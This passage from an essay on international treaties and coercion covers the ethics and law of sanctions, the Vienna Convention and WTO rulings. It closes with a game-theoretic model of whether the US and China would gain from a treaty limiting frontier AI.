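The agreement also had a compliance sanction, known as the snapback. If a participant reported serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. France, Britain and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned in September. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the three governments had accused Iran of violating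 the agreement and that Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons.

Governments still disagree about whether these sanctions are legally in force. In June 2026, the United States, Britain, France and five other countries called on all UN members to apply them in full (Arab News 2026, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*). Russia and China say the 2015 agreement removed the sanctions permanently. On 17 September, they vetoed a resolution that would have let UN experts continue monitoring them (Associated Press 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). They had been unable to veto the return of the sanctions, but monitoring needed a new vote in favour. By 1 October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

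This dispute makes it harder to offer Iran relief again. On 14 June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that ended more than three months of war and opened 60 days of negotiations. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported doubts that anyone could deliver the economic relief Iran wanted, because part of it would have to go through the divided Security Council. Iran also has reason to doubt any promise of relief after what happened in 2018. Suppose Iran values the relief at 8 and must give up something it values at 3 and cannot easily rebuild. If it sees only a one-in-three chance that the relief will last, the promise is worth about 2.7 to it, which is less than what it would give up, so it should refuse.

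### What joining does show

A government that joins an agreement shows that it preferred membership to the alternative it faced, given what it expected at the time. For Canada, the alternative was a US agreement with Mexico alone. Developing countries risked losing guaranteed access to the two largest markets, and Iran faced continued sanctions. Whether a gain over such an alternative should count in an agreement's favour is an ethical question.

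Joining is also better evidence about the government than about its citizens. Milner describes research by James Vreeland on the International Monetary Fund, whose loans come with conditions on economic policy. Vreeland finds that governments often choose these programmes because they want the policy changes that the loans require. Yet he also finds that the programmes reduce economic growth and shift income away from the poor, even after he accounts for countries in difficulty being more likely to ask for loans.

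Researchers usually judge whether a country gained by comparing it before and after it joined, or by comparing members with non-members. A before-and-after comparison uses the status quo baseline, so its result can include changes that would have happened without the agreement. A comparison with non-members comes closer to the outsider baseline. It can mislead if members already differed from non-members before joining, or if the agreement hurt the countries that stayed out. In the example of D, E and F, a researcher who compared F with an otherwise identical country outside the agreement would report a gain of 3, although F is 2 worse off than if nobody had signed.

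## Does a gain count if the alternative was a penalty?

A victim told "your money or your life" is better off paying than refusing, but that gain doesn't justify the robbery, because the robber had no right to force the choice. Similarly, a state that joins a treaty to escape a participation sanction is better off only compared with an alternative that other states created. Whether this gain counts in the treaty's favour depends on whether those states had a right to impose the sanction and whether the joining state had a right to carry on as before.

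### Threats, offers and rights

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* traces much of the modern debate to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who considered two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. An armed robber's demand for money is a threat under either one, since people can normally keep their money without being shot, and morally they ought to be able to.

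The normal and moral baselines conflict in Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick proposes using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the owner is making a threat.

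Sometimes the recipient prefers the normal course. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Scott Anderson describes a drug dealer who will stop supplying an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The customer wants the usual supply, so Nozick's rule makes this a threat, even if nobody has a right to buy the drugs. Similarly, a country that has long sold its goods freely abroad wants to keep doing so, so a tariff for refusing to sign a treaty is a threat whether or not anyone owes the country free trade.

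Alan Wertheimer, another philosopher, uses rights as the baseline. According to Gauthier's *Just Bargains*, Wertheimer holds that A coerces B only if A leaves B no reasonable choice but to accept, and A would violate B's rights or neglect a duty to B if B refused. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer coerces the swimmer, because lifeguards have a duty to rescue people. A prosecutor who offers a plea bargain does not coerce the defendant, even if the defendant has no good alternative, because the prosecutor has a right to bring the charge. On this account, a state that imposes a tariff coerces another state only if the other had a right to trade on the old terms.

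Nozick's rule makes almost every participation sanction a threat, so we learn little about whether a sanction is wrong by calling it a threat. Wertheimer's test makes the moral verdict part of the meaning of "coercion", so the dispute becomes one about what rights states have, which can be hard to establish. Anderson asks about a passer-by who demands an exorbitant price to rescue a drowning person when the rescue would be easy and safe. On Wertheimer's account, the demand is not coercive if the passer-by has no duty to rescue.

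Other philosophers define coercion without any moral judgement. In their view, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone, perhaps rightly. Kiener adds that the word may need different tests in different contexts. A threat to break someone's window wrongs the owner, but may be too minor to invalidate a contract the owner signs because of it. Similarly, a penalty can wrong a state without invalidating the agreement it signs.

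### What the state was entitled to keep

If a state's activity wrongly endangers others, stopping the activity takes away nothing the state was entitled to. So the state has no claim to be at least as well off under a treaty as it is today, or as it would be without one. The right comparison is with the entitlement baseline, which is how well off the state would be if everyone respected the others' rights.

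In the polluted-sea example, suppose that respecting everyone's rights would require the treaty's cuts and also require C to pay 1 billion dollars to A and 6 billion to B for the damage its waste has done. The entitlement positions of A, B and C are then 7, 1 and −3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty payoff, without side payments | 6 | −5 | 4 |
| Compared with no treaty | +14 | +15 | −6 |
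| Compared with the entitlement baseline | −1 | −6 | +7 |

C does worse under the treaty than with no treaty, but still gets 7 more than it is entitled to. B gains the most compared with no treaty, yet gets 6 less than it is entitled to. A payment of 7 from C would correct this but leave C with −3. Because C could get 12 by staying out if there were no penalty, it would agree to the payment only if the penalty were at least 15, which is more than the 9 that brought all three states into the original treaty.

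This shows only that C has no right to compensation for stopping, not that its neighbours may bomb its factories or keep medicine from its hospitals. The penalty therefore needs its own justification. A penalty is easiest to justify when members withhold something they were free to withhold, such as voluntary aid.

A permissible act can become undue pressure when someone attaches it to an unrelated demand. Kiener gives the example of threatening to report someone's crimes unless they enrol in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be legitimate, but it has nothing to do with the trial. A ban on importing the chemicals that C makes by polluting the sea is closely connected to the treaty's purpose, while a threat to withhold earthquake relief is not. Nordhaus's uniform tariff falls between the two, because it also covers goods that have little to do with emissions.

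### Disputed risks, civilians and double standards

The entitlement argument is easiest to apply when the harm is clear. Suppose instead that an activity is worth 10 billion dollars to one state and might cause 200 billion of damage elsewhere. The expected damage is 20 billion if the chance of damage is 10 per cent, but only 4 billion if it is 2 per cent. A government that believes the lower estimate will see a penalty as an attempt to take something it is entitled to keep, while its neighbours may see it as self-defence.

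Comparing expected harms and benefits does not settle what rights the parties have. People may drive even though driving endangers others, but nobody may force a stranger to play Russian roulette, even for a large prize. States would need to agree on how much risk one of them may impose without the others' consent, and on what evidence is enough. This is a serious difficulty for agreements on frontier AI, because informed people disagree about the size of the danger. Members could make a restriction temporary and promise compensation if the risk turns out to be small. Members who are confident that the danger is real should expect to pay little.

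Sanctions also hurt people who had no part in the decision. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo, and ordinary Iraqis suffered severely. A programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine began only in 1996. The entitlement argument cannot excuse this harm, because a child's claim to medicine does not depend on whether the government was entitled to its policy. The Council has since relied mainly on narrower measures, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, which are easier to defend but may put less pressure on the government.

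The problem is worse where citizens cannot remove their rulers. Anderson's *Supplement to Coercion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Thomas Pogge, who criticises rich countries for letting autocrats sell resources and sign agreements on behalf of people they repress. When such a ruler signs a treaty to escape sanctions, the signature shows little about whether the population gained.

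Many governments have profited from an activity they now want to stop, as rich countries did from burning coal. Their earlier use can change what other states are entitled to, although their hypocrisy does not entitle anyone else to harm third parties. Suppose the sea can safely absorb 90 tonnes of a chemical, and each of three states has an equal claim to 30. A has already discharged 50 tonnes, B 25 and C 5. Only 10 tonnes of capacity remain, although B is 5 tonnes below its share and C is 25 below. A complete ban would prevent C from using most of its share, and A would owe compensation because it has used 20 tonnes too many. If A penalised C for refusing an uncompensated ban, it would be using the penalty to protect its own excess.

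Someone has to make these judgements. Anderson explains that domestic law gives people a shared framework for telling coerced dealings from free ones. States have no comparable central authority, and they often know little about each other's motives. A government that decides for itself can describe any rival's activity as a danger. The Security Council could decide instead, but its permanent members can veto measures against themselves and their allies. An independent tribunal would be fairer if states accepted its authority, but the states most likely to lose would have the least reason to accept it.

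A penalty is easier to justify if those who impose it accept the same restrictions and would face the same penalty. Anderson notes that people can support criminal laws that coerce them, provided the laws apply to everyone. Members' willingness to accept the limits also suggests that they believe in the danger, although the same limits may burden some states far more than others.

### Bargains from an unjust starting position

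A deal can look deeply unfair and still not count as coercive under Wertheimer's test. In one of his cases, a woman's child will die without expensive surgery that the state refuses to fund, and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer considers the offer exploitative but not coercive, because the millionaire has no duty to pay. He compares her to a patient who must accept an amputation or die of gangrene, because that patient's consent is plainly valid.

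Gauthier objects to the comparison. Both people have lost their first preference, but the patient lost it to a physical fact and the mother to a public decision not to pay for the operation. Climate treaties can raise the same issue. If the sea were rising for natural reasons, a low-lying country that accepted harsh terms for help would be more like the patient. But other countries' emissions are contributing to the rise, so some of the states offering those terms helped create the need for help. Kiener reports the philosopher David Zimmerman's view that even an offer can be coercive if the party making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a better situation.

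Wertheimer would also consider what happens if such bargains are forbidden. Employers who may not demand sex in return for a job still need workers, so a ban gives applicants better terms. He argues that a ban on the millionaire's offer, however, would only leave the mother with one fewer option. Gauthier replies that allowing desperate bargains can worsen the inequality that makes people accept them.

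Whether a ban on hard bargaining would help weak states also depends on what strong states would do instead. If the United States and Europe could not have threatened to withdraw market access, they might have offered developing countries more for accepting the WTO's patent rules. But a donor that could no longer attach conditions to its aid might give less.

### Paying polluters to stop

A requirement that every state gain can mean paying polluters to stop doing harm. In climate policy, the countries most vulnerable to warming would pay. Gardiner, in *In Defense of Climate Ethics*, quotes Posner and Weisbach's statement that the best treaty could well require payments to rich countries like the United States, possibly even from Bangladesh. He compares such payments to protection money and considers the word "compensation" misleading, because the payer has no loss to make up. The polluter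 is only giving up something it should not have been doing.

Suppose a state earns 10 billion dollars from a polluting activity that costs its neighbour 30 billion. If the neighbour pays it 20 billion to stop, both are 10 billion better off than they would be without a treaty. But if the neighbour had a right not to suffer the damage, the deal leaves it 20 billion below its entitlement and the polluter 20 billion above. The polluter might reply that it isn't threatening anybody, because it would pollute anyway. But the slave owner in Nozick's example, who beats his slave every morning and offers to skip a beating if the slave does something for him, could give the same defence.

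Gardiner objects to extortion because it shows a lack of respect, breeds resentment and can start a downward spiral. Payments can also encourage the harm they are meant to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. Destroying the gas cost far less than the credits were worth, so factories had a reason to produce more of it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

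He also doubts that the scheme would achieve its own aims, because the most vulnerable countries are mostly poor and have little that large emitters want. In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 10 billion would stop the polluter without any payment, but a weak neighbour may be unable to impose one, so weakness affects a state's prospects under either method.

Posner and Weisbach reply that feasibility and justice are different questions, so a treaty can be unfair and still be the best one that states will sign. Gardiner partly accepts this from the victim's side, since someone who pays a ransom at least gets their daughter back. His objection is stronger when the advice goes to the polluter. He criticises the idea of "being your own feasibility constraint", where a government calls a fair treaty impossible when the obstacle is its own refusal to sign. Analysts who only predict that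 refusal do not make this mistake. But Posner and Weisbach also urge commentators to stop trying to right past wrongs through a climate treaty, and that advice could make a fairer treaty even less likely.

The objection does not apply to every payment. The developing countries that received money under the Montreal Protocol had a reasonable claim to some use of a technology that rich countries had used for decades, so the money compensated them for giving up something they were arguably entitled to.

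### When force makes a treaty void

Whether a state was entitled to its starting position matters much less in law than it does to these philosophers. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 52, a treaty is void if someone procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative. Germany used both kinds of pressure in March 1939, when its leaders threatened to bomb Prague and made Czechoslovakia's president, Emil Hácha, sign away the country's independence.

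Article 52 does not void every peace treaty, because it covers only force that violates the Charter's principles. The Charter permits military action authorised by the Security Council, as well as self-defence, so a defeated aggressor can sign a valid treaty. The same distinction would apply to any proposal to enforce limits on AI with military force.

Unlawful force has more drastic legal consequences than fraud or bribery. A deceived state can choose to challenge only the affected clauses if they can be separated from the rest, and it may lose its right to object if it later accepts the treaty. A treaty procured by unlawful force is void as a whole, and the Convention's rule on losing the right to object does not apply.

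Courts still look for evidence that an agreement was coerced. During its fishing dispute with Britain, Iceland complained that it had made a 1961 agreement while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose its 12-mile fishing limit. In 1973, the International Court of Justice accepted that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but found no evidence that force had produced this one.

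### Economic pressure

At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments feared that this would let states escape treaties they had come to dislike, since most negotiations involve some economic pressure. As a compromise, the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration (United Nations, 1969). The declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the Convention. States can challenge a treaty's validity only under the Convention, so economic pressure alone does not make a treaty void.

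The declaration applies to pressure over "any act relating to the conclusion of a treaty", so it could cover both the American threats against supporters of the shipping framework and a tariff on states that refuse to sign. But it condemns only pressure that violates sovereign equality and freedom of consent, and it does not specify which pressure does. The United Nations General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed against a state's political independence, but it also leaves unclear which measures count.

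The International Court of Justice considered that boundary in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in 1985. The Court ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels and laying mines, but found that the economic measures did not breach the ban in customary international law on intervening in another state's affairs. It explained that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it.

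The United States did have such a treaty with Nicaragua, a 1956 agreement on friendship and commerce, and the Court found that the embargo violated it. A GATT panel had already ruled in 1984 that the sugar quota cut was discriminatory under trade law. The Court's judgment therefore lets a state withhold benefits only if it never promised them. The judgment also gave very little reasoning on the economic measures, so a future court could still find that more extreme pressure amounts to unlawful intervention.

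For most large economies, the most important promises are their WTO commitments on tariff ceilings and equal treatment. The Vienna Convention prevents a climate club from simply overriding these rules with a new treaty. If only one of two WTO members has joined the club, their WTO commitments still govern their trade with each other.

Trade law allows exceptions for security, health and conservation. The United States used the conservation exception to defend a ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, because it had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had expected all of them to adopt essentially the same programme. The Appellate Body accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States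 had tried to negotiate more widely and agreed to recognise different programmes that were comparably effective. A penalty for staying out of an environmental treaty would therefore be more likely to be allowed if countries could avoid it by taking equivalent action without joining.

### Penalties on states outside the treaty

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. For rights, an outside state is presumed to consent unless it indicates otherwise.

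Article 34 does not stop a treaty's members from pressuring a state that stays out by withholding aid or trade that they don't owe it. But that state still has no legal duty to follow the treaty, and members cannot treat its refusal as a breach.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must end once the other state complies. If a treaty member cheats, an injured member may be able to suspend a trade concession as a countermeasure. A state that never joined has not broken the treaty, so members cannot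 justify an otherwise illegal tariff against it in this way.

A state outside a treaty may still have broken some other rule. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. Including a rule in a treaty is not enough to make it customary law. In 1969, the International Court of Justice refused to apply one treaty's method of dividing the continental shelf to West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty, because the method had not become customary law.

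In a 2025 advisory opinion, which is influential but not binding, the Court recognised a broader duty for climate change. It found that customary law requires all states, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This gives the entitlement argument some legal support, because a state that violates the duty was not entitled to continue as before. Injured states might then be able to take countermeasures, but only to induce compliance with that duty, and a state could comply without signing their treaty. The law is also unsettled on whether uninjured states may take countermeasures on behalf of others.

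### Valid consent and doubtful consent

A treaty can be valid even if the penalty that led a state to sign it was illegal. If a state signs because of a tariff that violates WTO rules, it can challenge the tariff, but the violation alone does not release it from the treaty.

| Pressure on a state to join | Is its consent legally valid? | When is the treaty morally doubtful? |
|---|---|---|
| Force that violates the UN Charter, or a threat of it | No | The law already rejects the treaty |
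| Threats against its negotiator | No | The law already rejects the consent |
| Security Council sanctions | Yes | If civilians bear severe harm, or the Council applies a double standard |
| Tariffs that violate trade commitments | Yes | If the state was not wrongly endangering others, or the tariff is excessive |
| Loss of voluntary aid | Yes | If the aid is unrelated to the treaty or people depend on it to survive |
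| Another state's demand for payment to stop causing harm | Yes | If that state had no right to cause the harm |

The most doubtful legally valid treaties are those in which powerful states use severe economic pressure to make a weaker state give up something it was entitled to. The developing countries that accepted the WTO's patent rules have a plausible complaint of this kind, although the United States and Europe could lawfully leave the old trade agreement. Iran's consent to nuclear limits is harder to judge. Its complaint is weak if its programme wrongly endangered other states and the sanctions were proportionate, but both points are disputed.

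## Would limits on frontier AI leave the leading states better off than no agreement?

Pressuring a state to join a treaty is easier to justify if the treaty would benefit that state anyway. Whether limits on frontier AI would benefit the United States and China, the two leading states, depends mainly on what each expects to happen without such limits.

### Why today's position is a poor guide

Neither government can keep today's position by refusing to sign a limit on AI, because its rival and its own companies would go on building more capable systems. The limit may still look like a loss compared with today because, as with a climate treaty, its costs, such as slower growth and foreign inspections, are easier to see than the harm it avoids.

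The gap between the two countries can also change quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American reasoning models. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe the panic this caused in the United States, although they doubt that China had caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of that size could disappear or double before diplomats finished negotiating a treaty.

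### A simple model of the race

Suppose two states are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. The figures below are invented and show changes from today's position, which counts as 0.

- *W* = 100 is the prize for winning the race.
- *L* = 60 is the loss if the rival wins.
- *X* = 500 is the loss from a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of the AI.
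- *T* = 10 is the value of a treaty that both states keep.
- *w* is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.

Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)[*wW* − (1 − *w*)*L*] − *qX*. The part in square brackets is the average payoff from winning and losing, weighted by the probability of each. In a catastrophe, the state loses *X* whichever side was ahead.

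| Chance of catastrophe | Race, *w* = 0.7 | Race, *w* = 0.5 | Race, *w* = 0.3 | Racing alone, *w* = 1 | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 20 | −12 | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 41 | 9.6 | −21.8 | 88 | 10 |
| 5% | 24.4 | −6 | −36.4 | 70 | 10 |
| 10% | −3.2 | −32 | −60.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | −58.4 | −84 | −109.6 | −20 | 10 |

If *V* stands for the part in square brackets, a state prefers the treaty once *q* exceeds (*V* − *T*)/(*V* + *X*). This threshold is about 7.6 per cent for a state with a 70 per cent chance of winning and about 1.9 per cent for an evenly matched state. A state with a 30 per cent chance prefers the treaty even if there is no danger of catastrophe, because it expects to lose the race.

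Compared with today, the treaty is worth 10 to every state at every level of risk, so the status quo baseline gives the same result in all of these cases.

A state that races while its rival holds back is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. This is the unsanctioned outsider baseline, and it beats the treaty until *q* reaches 15 per cent. Two evenly matched states therefore face three different situations:

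- If *q* is below 1.9 per cent, both prefer the race to the treaty.
- Between 1.9 and 15 per cent, both prefer the treaty to the race, but each would do better still by racing while the other held back.
- Above 15 per cent, each prefers to keep the treaty as long as the other does.

Sanctions matter most when the danger a government sees, *q*, is between 1.9 and 15 per cent. The penalty needed to make racing alone no better than the treaty is 90 − 600*q*, so it rises as *q* falls, from 30 at 10 per cent to 78 at 2 per cent.

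If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, the treaty is a Pareto improvement on the no-treaty baseline only when *q* exceeds 7.6 per cent. Side payments could lower this threshold to 1.9 per cent, because the follower gains so much from stopping the race. At *q* = 3 per cent, the leader needs a payment of about 25.4 to match what it expects from racing. The follower could pay this and still be 11.2 better off than in the race, although it would be 15.4 worse off than it is today.

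The model covers only the two racing states, but other countries share the danger with no chance of winning the prize. At *q* = 1 per cent, two evenly matched states would both race and expose everyone else to that risk.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how high the chance of catastrophe must be before the treaty becomes the better choice. A figure of 0 means the state prefers the treaty at any positive risk.

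| Assumption | Against a race, *w* = 0.7 | Against a race, *w* = 0.5 | Against a race, *w* = 0.3 | Against racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0 | 15% |
| Catastrophe costs 100 | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0 | 45% |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 8.2% |
| Losing the race costs nothing | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.8% | 15% |
| Losing the race costs 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
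| Treaty is worth −20 | 13.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Treaty is worth 30 | 4.0% | 0 | 0 | 11.7% |

In the model, fear of a rival's victory makes a treaty more attractive compared with a race that either side might lose, although people often cite this fear as a reason to race. It doesn't affect the temptation to race alone, since a state that races alone can't lose to its rival. But it makes a state more afraid of holding back while the other side cheats.

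Confidence has the opposite effect. If each state believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but each will refuse the treaty unless it puts *q* above 7.6 per cent.

The 15 per cent threshold holds only if the rival never responds. With only two states, the rival would probably start racing again once it noticed the cheating, so the temptation is to gain a head start in secret. If inspectors discover cheating early enough that an evenly matched state raises its chance of winning only to 60 per cent, cheating beats the treaty only while *q* is below 4.9 per cent. Good inspections can therefore partly replace sanctions.

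Racing alone may also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals may take extreme preventive action if they find American AI development threatening enough, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. A 20 per cent chance of losing 200 to an attack would lower the value of racing alone by 40. The treaty would then be better once the risk of catastrophe exceeded 8.3 per cent, rather than 15 per cent. But a state without a competitor could be more careful. If that halved the chance of catastrophe, and there were no risk of attack, racing alone would be better than the treaty until the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race reached 30 per cent.

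### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from this game. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a single-round version between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

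Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risk of misuse, loss of control or proliferation. The simple model above gives a similar result, since a high enough *q* makes restraint worthwhile.

In August 2026, a critic of the prisoner's dilemma comparison argued that it fits only if the risk of catastrophe is low. Above a certain risk, neither side wants to race if the other holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should do the same. A January 2026 commentary in Fortune also compared AI competition to a stag hunt, with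 the stag standing partly for avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as escalation caused by one side overestimating the other.

With the figures used here, the game changes once the probability of catastrophe reaches 15 per cent. The general formula for this threshold is (*W* − *T*)/(*W* + *X*). If the treaty is worth no more than today's position and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. People who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game applies because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

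Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent or more. A government that accepted a 10 per cent risk and the model's other figures would prefer the treaty to a two-sided race, but would most prefer to race alone.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If this means that each state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, the claim requires *q* above 1.9 per cent when the states are evenly matched, or above 7.6 per cent when one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If it means that neither state would want to break a working agreement even without penalties, the claim requires *q* above 15 per cent.

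Even then, each side needs to be fairly confident that the other will hold back. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and the states are evenly matched. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10 and racing is worth −20. If the rival races, holding back is worth −148 and racing is worth −84. A state should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do so. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without numbers, and concludes that an agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that each side is better off complying.

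*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a state which understood superintelligence would fear for its own survival, and so would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. It accepts that a reckless leader might go ahead with building it after seeing a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But it considers those odds far too optimistic, because nobody is close to being able to control such a system.

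The model supports the conditional part of this argument. If catastrophe is nearly certain, racing is worth close to −500 and no state gains from it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 70, so the supplement is right that some leaders would be tempted. But an evenly matched race at the same risk is worth −6, so even a tempted leader should prefer a treaty that reliably stops both sides.

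So far, the danger in the model has been the same whether one state races or both do. If each state's programme adds its own risk, a state can make itself safer by stopping even if its rival continues. Under the original figures, stopping is then the better response to a racing rival once each programme's risk exceeds about 15.4 per cent. This case is closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's position, because a state would need no assurance about its rival before stopping. Governments would still have to believe the risk is that high, which many informed people don't believe.

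### Does a close race make a truce easier?

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, when the opponent is ten miles from it, might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should call off the race if they can. Goldstein and Salib argue that the case for cooperation is stronger the closer the United States and China are to each other in the race, especially if both are averse to risk.

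In the model, the threshold at which both states prefer the treaty falls from 7.6 per cent in a 70–30 race to 1.9 per cent in an even one. The state more likely to win is harder to satisfy, and its chance of winning can't be lower than 50 per cent. Risk aversion, which the model leaves out, would make an even race still less attractive.

One objection is that the AI race has no finishing line and a larger lead may bring much larger rewards. If better AI speeds up AI research, each step ahead could be worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib reply that this gives a state already far ahead a reason to race harder. But when two states are nearly level, each gains little from its first steps because the other can match them.

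*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader and a laggard that build up knowledge over many rounds. New technologies can cause accidents that harm both. When the rewards for finishing first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If the laggard is too far behind, it can't compel the leader to make a deal.

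Stafford and Trager propose a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. They compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy. Money would work less well, because a laggard that received a single large payment could resume racing, and a leader making regular payments could stop once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

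The follower's choice also depends on the treaty's terms. A state with a 30 per cent chance of winning prefers the treaty at any level of risk only because the model values the treaty at 10 for both sides. If the treaty fixed the follower in second place and was worth −30 to it, the follower would prefer to race until *q* reached about 3.7 per cent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to secure a mutual deal. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests, from the history of nuclear weapons, that credible talks about control may have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If so, the best time for a treaty could come when both sides' systems are already very dangerous.

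### Do the major powers have a reason to negotiate?

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that any clever design can satisfy the major powers, because they lack incentives to agree. The United States can regulate its own companies through domestic law and needs little from other countries on AI. Under an agreement, the United States and China would both have to let outsiders see closely guarded information about their models and computing. Smaller powers care less about AI than the states they would need to constrain, and have little leverage over them.

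In the model, expensive inspections lower the treaty's value. If they reduce it from 10 to −20, the stronger state's threshold rises from 7.6 to 13 per cent. Leicht's argument is therefore compatible with a treaty if the perceived danger is high enough, but few governments thought it was when Leicht was writing, apparently in early 2025.

Leicht also points out that governments disagree about how important AI is. When the United States proposed sorting countries into three tiers of access to its advanced chips, India and the European Union did not respond as if their economies and security depended on the outcome. A government that expects little from AI will assign small values to *W*, *L* and *X*, so it will have no strong reason to race or to negotiate.

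Leicht expects governments to make narrow agreements in response to a crisis or an arms race that has become too expensive. Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships after Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Leicht attributes the treaty to this change in incentives, since reasonable arguments and high costs had not stopped the race in the previous four years.

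### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the summit, held from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

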